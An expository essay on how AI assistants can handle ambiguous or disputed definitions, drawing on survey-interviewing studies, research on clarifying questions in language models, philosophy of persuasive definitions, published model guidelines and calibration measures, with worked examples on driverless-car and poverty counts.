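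Critics worried that interviewers who improvise would each steer respondents in their own direction. West, Conrad and colleagues (2018) tested this in a national face-to-face survey in Germany, reported in *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?* They sampled employed people from government records, so they could compare answers with official values (*Nonresponse and Measurement Error Variance among Interviewers in Standardized and Conversational Interviewing*). Conversational interviewing improved the answers. Any tendency for one interviewer's respondents to answer alike grew only slightly, not enough to cancel the gain.

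By 2020, twelve studies had examined the two techniques across different samples, languages and ways of conducting an interview. They consistently found that conversational interviewing made answers more accurate without making them depend more on who asked the questions. Conversational interviews usually took longer, though the German experiment found no effect on response times.

### People often don't know they need help

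The most useful finding for an assistant is that people rarely ask what a word means. In the 2000 study, the conversational interviewers told respondents that official definitions might differ from their own ideas, and encouraged them to ask if they had even the slightest doubt. In the interviews that Conrad and Schober transcribed, respondents asked on only 6 of 165 questions. Interviewers clarified 143, nearly always without being asked. Even in the laboratory, where half of the cases were complicated, respondents who could ask for help did so on only 47% of the complicated ones.

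People may stay silent because asking takes effort or makes them look ignorant, or because they don't suspect that they've misunderstood. A 1999 experiment by Conrad and Schober helps separate these explanations. Respondents answered survey questions on a computer, where they could click for a definition with no interviewer to judge them. Those told to get definitions to make sure they understood clicked in 83% of the complicated cases, compared with 23% for those told only that definitions were available. Clicking was equally easy for both groups, so most of the people who didn't click probably saw no reason to.

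An offer such as "let me know if you'd like me to clarify" is therefore a weak safeguard. It resembles the instruction that got only 23% of respondents to click, and it works only if users question the meaning of a word they think they know.

An irrelevant detail from a definition can prompt people to look up the rest. In a 2001 experiment that Conrad and Schober describe, respondents clicked for the definition 25% of the time when the questions kept their original wording. When the researchers added a part of the definition that didn't apply, such as a note that live-in servants count as living in a house, they clicked 43% of the time. The odd detail apparently suggested that the word had a special meaning. Adding the part that did apply brought no increase, perhaps because respondents felt they already had what they needed. An assistant might get a similar effect by mentioning that a count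 of states includes Virginia's crash-cushion trucks, although nobody seems to have tested this.

Showing everyone the definition doesn't fully solve the problem either. Spiegelman and Conrad (2025), in *Improving Understanding of Survey Questions with Multimodal Clarification*, gave 1,014 people an online survey with written definitions, spoken definitions, both or neither. One question asked how many hours of television people had watched, and its definition excluded films, streaming and anything seen on a phone. Definitions brought answers only slightly closer to the intended meaning. The most effective version, short bullet points with a short recording, moved answers by about a fifth of a standard deviation compared with no definition.

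Judging by the time they spent on the page, respondents read the question and its definition in full only 29% of the time when the definition was a dense paragraph, and 65% of the time when it was a few bullet points. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of bullet points, because a shorter text takes less time to read and so has a lower threshold for counting as read. Still, it suggests that an assistant can't count on users to read a careful paragraph of definitions.

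Asking about every ambiguous word would be a mistake too, since many misunderstandings do no harm. In a study of questions about smoking, respondents differed from the survey's designers on at least one part of a definition 59% of the time, but they gave unreliable answers in only 45% of those cases. Someone who wrongly thinks that cigars count as cigarettes will still answer correctly if they've never smoked either. About three-quarters of the clarifications in the transcribed telephone interviews didn't change the answer.

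Interviewers find it hard to tell when respondents need help. In 111 interviews from the German experiment, they sometimes gave clarifications to respondents who had shown no sign of confusion, according to *Interviewer-respondent Interactions in Conversational and Standardized Interviewing*. This takes time, but interviewers who waited for signs of confusion would miss the respondent who confidently counts a sister at college.

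### Where an assistant differs from an interviewer

A survey has one official definition for each term, and the interviewer knows it, so a respondent who is told that lamps aren't furniture can accept this as the survey's rule even if it seems odd. A public dispute may have no official definition, and an assistant that announced that testing doesn't count as "allowing" driverless cars would be making up a rule. If a statute settles the user's question, the assistant should supply the legal definition, much as an interviewer would. Otherwise, it can explain which definitions people use, but it can't correct the user.

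The 87% accuracy figure is the share of answers that matched official definitions, so it can't show how well assistants handle terms that have none, such as "driverless state". For those terms, a better test would be whether the answer served the user's purpose.

Opinion surveys are closer to the assistant's situation. For *The Benefits of Conversational Interviewing Are Independent of Who Asks the Questions* (2020), Hubbard, Conrad and Antoun asked 490 people five factual and five opinion questions, then repeated the questions in either a standardised or a conversational interview. Respondents changed 28% of their opinion answers in the conversational interviews and 20% in the standardised ones. The researchers interpret the extra changes as a sign of better understanding.

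That is debatable. In a question about driving while tired, for example, the researchers defined "extremely risky" as causing an accident every time. People who changed their answer after hearing this understood the researchers better, but they hadn't necessarily been wrong about what "extremely risky" means. The overall pattern held when the researchers left that question out. An assistant can similarly move users towards whichever definition it presents.

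Users of an assistant also differ from survey respondents in that they ask the questions instead of answering them. A respondent who misunderstands a question loses nothing, though the researcher gets bad data, while a user who misunderstands an answer may act on it. Users may therefore be more alert to definitions, and a 2003 experiment partly supports this. Participants saw floor plans and similar materials and could click on words such as "bedroom" for a definition. Some were answering a survey, and others were looking up information for a purpose, such as finding the rent in a table sorted by number of bedrooms. In complicated cases, where participants needed the definition, the survey group clicked 23% of the time and the search group 48%. Even people with a reason to care didn't check the definition in about half of these cases.

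An assistant that communicates by text also gets fewer clues than a telephone interviewer. Telephone respondents paused longer and said "um" and "uh" more often when their circumstances were complicated. Interviewers who scored well on a test of noticing these signals finished conversational interviews in about three minutes, half a minute faster than their colleagues, with no clear difference in how many answers changed. A typed question about driverless cars has no audible pauses, so the assistant has to rely on the different counting rules it has found and anything the user has said about their purpose.

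### Language models that ask questions

Language models tend to guess what an ambiguous request means instead of asking. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) suggests that a common training method encourages this. Developers show people several possible replies to a message, ask which is best, and train the model to produce more replies like the ones chosen. A clarifying question looks incomplete next to a full answer, even one based on a guess, and the people comparing them never see how much the user's clarification would have improved the next reply.

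Zhang and colleagues changed what the comparison takes into account:

1. Take a question with several acceptable answers, and simulate one user for each answer.
2. Have a model produce some direct answers and some clarifying questions.
3. Let each simulated user reply to the clarifying questions, and have a model answer again using that reply.
4. Prefer whichever opening leads to the expected answer for the most users. If a direct answer does as well as a question, prefer the direct answer.

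In tests on three small models, using questions that people had typed into Google, the method improved a combined score for finding the right answers and avoiding wrong ones by 4 to 5% over the usual training. It also made the models about 3% more accurate at judging whether to ask. These gains are modest. The rule for ties matters as much as the simulation, because without it a model might learn to ask whenever a question does no harm.

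*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) builds on this idea, starting from the principle that a question's value depends on how much its answer improves what follows. It describes other ways to train models through simulated interaction, such as selecting whole conversations that raise the likelihood of the response a well-informed model would give.

A model that decides to ask also has to choose a useful question. *QuestBench* (2025) gave models reasoning problems with missing information and scored whether they picked the right question to get it. OpenAI's o1-preview picked correctly in 91% of one set of maths problems, but in only 50% of the logic problems and 42% of the planning problems. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current models, but the uneven results suggest that skill at asking in one kind of task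 may not carry over to another.

More reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model more likely to ask what the user means. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, tested models on ambiguous questions at several levels of reasoning effort. GPT-5.4-mini rarely asked for clarification at any level above low, and other reasoning models behaved similarly. The researchers think the models used the extra effort to improve their answers instead of considering whether they had understood the question. A user who chooses a higher-effort setting for an important query might therefore get a more thorough answer to a question they didn't ask.

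Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built REVOIR, a system that explicitly decides whether to ask the user a clarifying question. It lists several things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's reply to a possible question, estimates how much that reply would improve the final answer, and subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks the question if the result is higher than the value of answering immediately.

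The tests of REVOIR also included household tasks, such as making an omelette for someone with unstated preferences like non-dairy milk. With examples of other users' preferences to learn from, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44%, although it asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about six points better than a system that always asked.

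When simulated users could correct a bad answer with little effort, REVOIR asked fewer questions and relied on the corrections. That is sensible if users notice the error. But a user who wanted the 21 states with general deployment and reads "28 states allow driverless cars" can't notice it, because nothing in the sentence looks wrong. An assistant can rely on corrections instead of questions only if its answer states which definition it used.

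Much less is known about how real people react to an assistant's questions. Zhang and colleagues used language models to play the users, as did Nguyen-Hien and colleagues. Human checkers agreed with REVOIR's simulated users about whether to accept an answer in a reasonable 72 of 89 cases, but simulated users may be far more patient than people. In the 2000 telephone study, 83% of the people due for a conversational second interview took part, compared with 90% for a standardised one. That difference could easily be chance, and everyone in the study had already agreed to two interviews, whereas a chatbot user who wants a quick number hasn't agreed to answer any questions.

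### Comparing the costs

People weigh asking against answering right away in everyday conversation. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) asked 125 people to imagine situations such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. The bartender can list everything, list only some of the drinks, or ask what the customer likes. When the customer's preference was unclear, participants were more likely to ask, and less likely to list everything, if there were many drinks. When they could guess the preference and the list was long, they more often named only the drinks the customer would probably want.

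In a second experiment, another 120 people responded to requests such as fetching a pot from a cabinet. They were much more inclined to ask when there were two cabinets instead of one, but a third cabinet made no further difference. They were also somewhat more inclined to ask when a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

The same reasoning gives an assistant a rule: choose the option with the lowest expected cost.

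- Answering under the likeliest reading costs *p* × *L*, where *p* is the chance that this reading is wrong and *L* is the cost of a misreading.
- Answering under several readings costs *d* + *u* × *L*, where *d* is the cost of the longer answer and *u* is the chance that none of the readings is the right one.
- Asking first costs *q* + *r*, where *q* is the cost of the question and *r* is the expected cost that remains after the user replies.

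*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) proves a similar condition for robots that receive unclear instructions. Asking is best only when the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the burden of asking. *Value of Information* (2026) applies the principle to a choice between several questions. The assistant asks the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it, and stops when no question is worth that burden.

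Suppose there is a 30% chance that the most likely reading is wrong. The penalty is 5 for a misreading, 1 for a question, and 0.5 for the extra length of an answer with two readings, so the user would put up with five questions to avoid one misreading. Assume for now that one of the two readings is always right, that the user's reply to a question settles what they mean, and that users who get a single reading never notice the label saying which one it is.

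| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest reading | 0.3 × 5 | 1.5 |
| Ask first | 1 + 0 | 1.0 |
| Two readings | 0.5 + 0 × 5 | 0.5 |

Asking is better than guessing, but when one extra clause would cover both readings, the assistant should give both instead of asking. Under these assumptions, giving both readings is better than giving one whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above 10%. A later section explains how to estimate that chance.

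Each assumption can change the result. If everyone notices the label and corrects a wrong reading at a penalty of 1, the single labelled reading has an expected penalty of only 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 and becomes the best choice. But if half of the users miss the label, its expected penalty rises to 0.3 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5) = 0.9. More than five in six users would have to notice the label for the single reading to beat the answer with two readings, and the survey experiments suggest that fewer would.

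Asking can also fail because the user may not know which meaning they want. If this happens with one user in five, and the assistant then gives both readings, the expected burden of asking is 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.1. This is a real possibility for "driverless", because many people have never considered whether test permits should count.

Finally, two readings may not be enough. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the user means something else, such as states where they can already ride in a robotaxi. Then the best choice depends on how much a misreading matters:

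| Cost of a misreading | Likeliest reading | Two readings | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.30** | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.50 | **0.75** | 1.00 |
| 50 | 15.00 | 3.00 | **1.00** |

The top row might describe someone who is idly curious, the middle row a student writing an overview, and the bottom row a haulier about to send a truck through several states. The assistant is equally unsure what each of them means, but it should give the curious person one labelled number, give the student two, and ask the haulier what they mean. With these figures, giving two readings is the best choice when the penalty for a misreading is between 2 and 10.

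The numbers are only judgements, since an assistant can't measure a user's annoyance precisely. The rule is useful mainly because it shows which facts matter. If every reading gives the same answer, a misreading does no harm, so the assistant should answer without asking. If someone asks whether at least twenty states allow driverless cars, the assistant can say yes, since the possible counts of 21, 28 and 36 are all above twenty. A system that asks whenever it is uncertain would ask an unnecessary question here. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with two methods that ask questions to reduce uncertainty. With GPT-5.4-mini, when the conversation ended with the assistant's answer, all three were about equally accurate, with one of the other two slightly ahead, but those two asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR.

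The number of readings also affects whether to ask. The ambiguous test questions that Zhang and colleagues used had 3.7 acceptable answers on average. An assistant can list two counts of states in a clause, but six would take a paragraph that many people won't read, so asking which one the user means may be quicker. The assistant could also give the two most likely readings first and then ask whether the user needs a different one.

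When the assistant asks, it should ask about a case that would change the answer. "Should I include states that only allow testing with a driver on board?" needs only a yes or no, and it lets users who hadn't thought about testing know they have a choice. "What do you mean by driverless?" is harder to answer, because many people can't define words they use every day. The haulier needs a different question, such as whether anyone will be in the truck's cab. The assistant shouldn't ask most users whether to count Virginia's crash-cushion trucks, because the answer would change the total by only one.

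Asking has another drawback when the number is part of a public dispute. If the assistant asks a union organiser and an industry lobbyist which states to count, each can choose the rule that suits their side. Giving both of them the same two readings avoids this, which is a good reason to prefer the longer answer for disputed figures even when a question would be slightly easier for the user.

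## Handling a dispute over which definition should be used

Two people can know each other's definitions and still disagree about which one to use. For example, legislators may agree on every ingredient of a burrito but not on whether to tax it as a sandwich. Chalmers's method of barring the disputed word would confirm that they agree on the facts, but it wouldn't settle what to write in the law. Miranda Vilchis similarly points out that two people may learn that they use "fish" differently and keep arguing about whether a whale is one.

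### Definitions that move attitudes

The philosopher Charles Stevenson argued in *Persuasive Definitions* (1938) that many words have an emotive meaning as well as a descriptive one. The descriptive meaning determines what the word applies to, and the emotive meaning is the approval or disapproval that comes with it. A *persuasive definition* changes the descriptive meaning but leaves the emotive meaning largely unchanged, in order to redirect people's attitudes. The speaker may do this knowingly or unknowingly.

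Stevenson imagined a community that admires "cultured" people, meaning those who have read widely and know the arts. Someone who cares more about imagination announces that "true culture" is imaginative sensitivity. If the others accept this, they will start to admire imaginative people, although nobody has given them a reason to. Stevenson thought that "true" or "real" in front of a word was often a sign of a persuasive definition.

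The Ludwig Institute's definition of "functionally unemployed" is arguably a persuasive definition, because it extends the alarm people feel about unemployment to full-time workers on very low pay. This can be true even if the institute is entirely sincere about low pay.

Stevenson's account explains how a definition affects people, but it doesn't help them decide whether to accept it. Campaigners who widened the legal meaning of "rape" to include forced sex within marriage kept the word's condemnation and changed what it covered, so their definition fits Stevenson's description. But they also argued that being married to the attacker doesn't make the act any less wrong to the victim. An assistant should look for the reason behind a definition and report it, because treating every emotionally charged definition as a trick would mean dismissing this one too.

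### Asking what the definition is for

In *Defining Reality* (2003), the rhetoric scholar Edward Schiappa proposed that people ask what should count as X in a particular context and for a particular purpose, instead of asking "What is X?"

The 1818 New York trial *Maurice v. Judd* shows what difference this makes. State law required the inspection of "fish oil", and an inspector sued a merchant over casks of uninspected whale oil. The naturalist Samuel Mitchill testified that whales aren't fish, but the jury sided with the inspector. Asking Schiappa's question would have focused the trial on the purpose of the inspections. If it was to protect buyers from impure oil, the court could have asked whether whale oil was impure as often as cod oil. Biologists class whales as mammals for a different purpose, which is to group animals that have a lot in common.

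One of Schiappa's cases is the definition of a wetland. During the 1988 presidential campaign, George H. W. Bush promised "no net loss" of wetlands. In 1991, his administration proposed a narrower definition that would have removed large areas from federal protection. Developers could then have drained the excluded land without the figures showing any loss of "wetlands". The government never adopted the proposal.

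People with different purposes will answer Schiappa's question differently. A farmer may want to plant a wet field while a neighbour wants it to absorb floodwater, and the question gives no way to decide whose purpose matters more. People can also start with the definition they want and then think of a purpose to suit it. Even so, the farmer and the neighbour now know what they are arguing about, and an assistant can help with part of it, such as how much floodwater the field absorbs.

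### Negotiating the use of a word

David Plunkett and Tim Sundell, in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013), use the term *metalinguistic negotiation* for disputes in which people argue for a way of using a word simply by using it that way. They discuss an argument about whether Secretariat, a champion racehorse, was an athlete. Both sides know how fast the horse ran and which races it won. If one side uses "athlete" only for humans and the other doesn't, their sentences don't strictly contradict each other, which raises the question of whether they really disagree.

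Plunkett and Sundell say yes. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Two people disagree if they accept things that conflict. The conflict doesn't have to be between the literal meanings of their sentences.
2. People convey more than the literal meaning of what they say. Someone who calls a mild curry "spicy" may be telling the cook what standard to use.
3. Views about how to use a word can conflict.
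4. People who mean different things by a word can therefore have a real disagreement about how to use it. The disagreement may be worth having if something depends on the word, such as who gets a place on a list of great athletes.

The usual objection to calling this a dispute about words is that it misdescribes what people care about. Someone who says that waterboarding is torture is talking about what interrogators did to a prisoner, and would probably be annoyed to hear that the argument is about English vocabulary. Plunkett and Sundell reply that speakers needn't be aware of everything they do with language, which is plausible, since most people can't explain the grammar they use either. An assistant can ask what would follow if the word applied, without having to tell users what they are really arguing about. For "torture", the consequences include criminal charges against the interrogators.

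### Findings that depend on a value judgement

In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2018), the philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova calls an empirical claim about a cause or a correlation a *mixed claim* if the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement. "Long commutes reduce well-being" is an example. Researchers can time a commute without deciding what is good for people, but they can't measure well-being without doing so. If one team defines well-being as pleasant feelings and another as satisfaction with life, they may get different results from the same commuters.

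Alexandrova doesn't want scientists to give up mixed claims, because the public wants to know about well-being, not just questionnaire scores. Researchers should instead state the value judgement openly, check whether it is controversial, and, if it is, consult the people affected.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel distinguished between judging something to be good and describing how far it meets a given standard. On this view, researchers could report that commuting lowers life satisfaction and leave readers to decide whether life satisfaction amounts to well-being. Alexandrova objects that someone still had to decide that life satisfaction was worth measuring, and that readers will treat the result as a finding about well-being whatever the researchers call it. An assistant should still describe what was measured, since "commuters report lower life satisfaction" is easier to check than "commuting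 is bad for you". But leaving the value judgement to the reader doesn't make the choice of measure neutral.

### Four cases and four responses

An assistant should settle what the facts can settle before it treats anything as a matter of choice. The facts may put a disputed figure in any of four positions:

| What the assistant finds | What it should do |
|---|---|
| The figure is false under every reasonable reading | Call it false |
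| The figure is true only under a reading its audience wouldn't expect | Call it misleading and explain why |
| Several figures are each true under a reasonable reading | Report them side by side, with their counting rules |
| People accept the figures but dispute which reading suits a decision | Explain what each choice implies |

The word "reasonable" matters here because anyone can rescue a false claim by inventing a definition. More than half of Americans have no job if children and retired people are counted, but nobody who discusses the labour market calls a child unemployed. A definition is reasonable if people who know the subject already use it, or if someone can justify it without relying on the answer they hope to get.

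The claim "No US state lets a car drive on public roads with nobody in it" is false. The IIHS table lists 21 states that let companies deploy such vehicles generally, and people in Phoenix already ride in Waymo taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Several of the 21 states require a permit, but they still allow the vehicles. The assistant should say that the claim is false, because starting with "It depends what you mean by driverless" would suggest that the claim had some merit.

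The sentence "Nearly a quarter of American workers are unemployed" is a misleading report of the Ludwig Institute's 23.5%. A good reply would be, "That's misleading. The 23.5% includes people who work full time for very low pay. The official unemployment rate for October 2026 was 4.1%." The institute's own phrase, "functionally unemployed", doesn't deserve the same criticism when its definition is attached. The problem arises when someone drops "functionally" for an audience that doesn't know the definition. To judge what an audience expects, an assistant can ask whether typical readers, on learning the counting rule, would think they had been told something different. Calling the sentence misleading is not a claim about whether its author meant to mislead.

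Whether children or older people are more likely to be poor in the United States depends on which of two Census Bureau measures is used. The official measure compares a family's cash income before tax with a threshold derived from food costs in the 1960s. By that measure, about 14% of children and 10% of people aged 65 and over were poor in 2024. The supplemental measure adds tax credits and benefits such as food aid, and subtracts taxes, medical costs and some other expenses. It gives about 13% for children and 15% for older people.

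The answer is therefore "children" by one measure and "older people" by the other. Tax credits and food aid help many families with children, while medical bills are a bigger burden for older people. The assistant should give both answers and explain why they differ. It shouldn't average the percentages, because the average wouldn't match any definition of poverty.

Suppose a town has 10,000 children and 10,000 people over 65, and each group's poverty rate matches the national rate for that group. The council wants to divide $1 million between services for the two groups in proportion to how many people in each are poor, so it has to choose a definition of poverty.

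| Measure | Poor children | Poor older people | Money for children | Money for older people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 1,400 | 1,000 | $583,000 | $417,000 |
| Supplemental | 1,300 | 1,500 | $464,000 | $536,000 |

The assistant should show the council that the choice of measure moves about $119,000 from one group to the other, and explain that the official measure doesn't count the tax credits and food aid that families already receive. If the council has said it wants to help people who are still short of money after existing benefits, the assistant can add that the supplemental measure fits that aim better. This applies Schiappa's question to the council's stated purpose, and answering it doesn't require a view on whether children matter more than older people. If the councillors disagree about the aim, they have to settle that themselves.

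The assistant should still correct factual errors. If a councillor says that the official measure includes food aid when it does not, the assistant should point this out, even if the dispute also involves a sincere disagreement about values.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies publish documents on how their models should handle contested questions, and OpenAI's is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current edition on 29 October 2026. That edition is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and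 choose for themselves. In a dispute over definitions, honesty favours stating the counting rule, and human agency favours letting the user choose which rule to use.

The October 2025 edition shows how OpenAI has applied such values. OpenAI (2025) asked models to answer factual questions from the best evidence. On moral questions, models should generally describe the competing views without taking a stance, though they should say plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong. They should give the strongest arguments for each position, but avoid "false neutrality" when there is no valid opposing view. For example, if asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, a model should say yes rather than call the matter complex.

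The same edition treated selective emphasis and omitting viewpoints as ways of steering users. It also classed deliberately withholding information that would materially change someone's understanding as a form of lying. An assistant would break that rule if it knew the 23.5% figure included full-time workers and deliberately left this out.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new edition similar to the old in philosophy and practice, so the older wording probably still reflects OpenAI's approach, though individual rules may have changed. Mowshowitz's main new criticism was that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Disputes over definitions often lack obvious answers. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an earlier update, in August 2026, clarified how models should handle false or unsupported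 premises. This matters when a user asks why no state allows empty cars, because the question assumes a false claim.

OpenAI doesn't want models to choose which instructions to follow based on the company's view of what is good for society. In a March 2026 post, OpenAI wrote that this would put it in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A model that decides for all its users what should count as poverty raises a similar worry.

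Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets out the character and values that the company wants its models to have. Under it, Claude should give balanced information on contested political and moral questions, use neutral terms and generally avoid volunteering opinions, but it should not present false balance when the evidence is clear. The constitution's honesty standard also rules out creating a false impression through a technically true statement, which is what usually happens in the misleading cases above.

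Anthropic had already put some of this into Claude's system prompt, the instructions that a model receives with every conversation. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude was instructed to use neutral terminology and to be able to pass an "Ideological Turing Test", which means stating a view so well that its supporters would take the speaker for one of them. This is a good standard for describing definitions. When an assistant explains why a truck with a safety operator might or might not count as "driverless", a Teamster should find the union's reasons in the explanation.

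Under the 2025 Model Spec, developers who built products on OpenAI's models could override the default of objectivity. OpenAI gave the example of a chatbot told to argue against affirmative action, and acknowledged that the user might not know about the instruction. A trade association could presumably build a chatbot that used only its own definition of deployment. However, OpenAI said that ChatGPT must not let third-party customisation introduce biases or omissions that could undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

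The developer may also be a party to the dispute. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* points out that the constitution doesn't resolve how Claude's expected loyalty to Anthropic might affect its answers to people comparing it with competitors. For example, the answer to which company's AI is "safest" depends on whether "safe" means refusing dangerous requests, resisting hackers or staying within authorised tasks. Claude should give Anthropic's preferred definition no more weight than a rival's.

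### False balance and the choice of definitions

False balance means giving a weak claim the same standing as a strong one. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff documented an example in *Balance as Bias* (2004), a study of how four leading US newspapers covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. More than half of the sampled articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone explained it, although climate scientists overwhelmingly supported the first.

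Giving each view space in proportion to its support works well for claims about the climate, but less well for definitions. OpenAI asked for this in its 2025 text, which tied attention to a view's "acceptance and evidential support". Evidence can show how many people use a definition, or whether two coders can apply it consistently, but it can't show that the supplemental measure is what poverty really is. An assistant that relied on acceptance alone would always favour the established definition, which for much of the twentieth century would have meant a definition of rape that excluded rape by a husband.

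It is better to put the most familiar definition first, since most users will have it in mind, and to add a less common one if someone has a serious reason for using it and it changes the answer.

The assistant still has to decide which definitions to mention, and no choice is completely neutral. An answer that gives 28 and 21 as the numbers of states allowing driverless vehicles leaves out the 36 that allow at least testing. A user who wants to know how many states allow the technology on their roads in any form might object. The order and the labels matter too. "Full deployment" sounds more impressive than "deployment with or without restrictions", even when both cover the same states.

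The assistant can at least select definitions by the same rule for everyone. It could include the definition in the relevant law or official statistics and the one each side uses, then drop any that don't change the answer. This rule favours groups organised enough to publish definitions. For example, the industry association has a rule for counting deployment statutes, but people who are nervous about meeting a car with nobody in it have no association to write one. If the assistant notices such a gap, it can add a definition for them, which here would count the states where such a car could legally be on the road. It can't include every definition, so it should be ready to explain why it left one out.

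The assistant can still argue for one definition when a user asks it to. If a union official wants the best case for treating a truck with an operator aboard as driverless, the assistant can write it, as it would write the opposite case for a lobbyist. But it shouldn't present either case as its answer to a neutral question.

### The authority of official definitions

A legal definition settles the dispute for someone who has to obey the statute. Official statistics have a different kind of authority. The unemployment rate follows a published rule that the Bureau of Labor Statistics applies to everyone, and it has a long history for comparison. That makes the Bureau's definition a sensible default, but the Bureau doesn't decide what "unemployed" means in every conversation.

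A legal definition applies only to the law it belongs to. The verdict in *Maurice v. Judd* meant that whale oil needed inspection in New York, but it didn't affect zoology. Soon afterwards, the state legislature exempted whale oil from inspection. If a state's law doesn't mention driverless vehicles, there may be no legal definition to apply.

The official body may also have a stake in the outcome. Under a 2002 US Justice Department memo, physical pain counted as torture only if it was as severe as the pain that accompanies organ failure or death. The department withdrew the memo in 2004. The UN Convention against Torture, which the United States had ratified, refers to severe pain or suffering, physical or mental, and doesn't mention organ failure. An assistant asked in 2003 whether a technique was torture should have reported the memo's definition as the government's position and included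 the treaty's wording, because giving only the memo's definition would have meant taking the government's side.

Chalmers observes that what people *ought* to count as torture may be a serious practical question. An official definition is one answer to it. People can obey the law and still argue that its definition is bad.

### Defending a narrow claim to promote a broad one

In 2005, the philosopher Nicholas Shackel described a tactic that he named after the *motte and bailey*, a type of medieval castle. The bailey is the land where people want to live, and the motte is the fortified mound they retreat to when attacked. A speaker using the tactic promotes a broad claim, retreats to a narrower one when challenged, and returns to the broad one once the critics have gone.

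Suppose a campaigner writes that robotaxis are banned in most of America. When challenged, the campaigner says this only meant that most states haven't given general permission for vehicles with nobody aboard, but a week later uses "banned" again in the headline of the next leaflet. The narrower claim is true, since 29 states are outside the group of 21 in the July 2026 table. But those 29 include Arkansas, which lets companies remove the driver after six months, and fourteen states for which IIHS lists no provision, so the narrower claim doesn't support the word "banned".

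A lobbyist can do the same in the other direction by announcing that most of the country has accepted driverless trucks, then citing the number of states that allow testing when challenged.

The assistant's best response is to state both claims and say which one the evidence supports: "Most states haven't given general permission, but that isn't the same as a ban." If the user later goes back to "banned", the assistant should repeat the correction rather than assume the earlier concession settled the matter.

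An AI assistant should be slow to accuse anyone of the tactic of defending a narrow claim when criticized and then returning to a broader one. People who narrow a claim after criticism and stick to the narrower version are doing what critics hope for. In a large movement, some members may believe the broad claim and others only the narrow one, without anyone switching between them. The accusation is fair only when the same speaker returns to a claim they have declined to defend, and even then the assistant can correct the claim without mentioning the tactic.

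Assistants can fall into the same pattern. An answer might open with "Most states allow driverless cars" in bold and mention seven lines later that some of those states permit only certain vehicles. The assistant can point to the later line if someone complains, but many users will have stopped reading before they reach it.

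## Stating confidence when a question has several readings

An assistant that reports 28, 21 and 36 states side by side also needs to say how likely each count is to be right. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) points out that most methods for measuring a language model's uncertainty produce a single score for the whole answer. That works when a question has one meaning, but when it has several, the score mixes doubt about what the user means with doubt about the facts.

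### Two measures of calibration

In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) call a system well *calibrated* if, on new questions, it is right about as often as its confidence predicts. For example, about ninety of a hundred answers given with 90% confidence should be right.

The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome:

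Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of answers, pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and oᵢ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence and averages the gap in each group, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |share right in group b − average confidence in group b|

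Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions. It is 90% confident in 60 of the answers and gets 48 of those right (80%). It is 60% confident in the other 40 and gets 24 right (60%). The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06, and the Brier score is 0.198.

A second assistant gives the same answers but reports 72% confidence every time. Since 72 of the 100 answers are right, its ECE is zero, although its confidence never helps a user decide which answers to check. Its Brier score is slightly worse, at 0.202, because the Brier score also measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that an assistant's confidence is useful.

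Both measures need to know whether each answer was right. For an ambiguous question, that depends on what the user meant.

### One answer and three readings

The chance that an unlabelled answer is right is a sum over the readings:

P(answer is right) = Σ P(reading) × P(answer is right, given that reading)

Suppose a user asks how many states allow driverless cars, and the assistant is 90% confident in its count under each of three readings. The weights in the second column are invented for the example.

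| Reading | Chance the user means it | Count | Confidence in the count | Chance that the bare number is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any form of deployment | 0.5 | 28 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| General deployment with nobody aboard from the start | 0.3 | 21 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Testing or deployment | 0.2 | 36 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

If an assistant doesn't say which definition it is using, its best answer is "28", which is right only 45% of the time. An assistant that says "28 states, and I'm 90% sure" is therefore twice as confident as it should be. Its research may be excellent, but the 90% applies only when the user means any form of deployment, and half of users mean something else.

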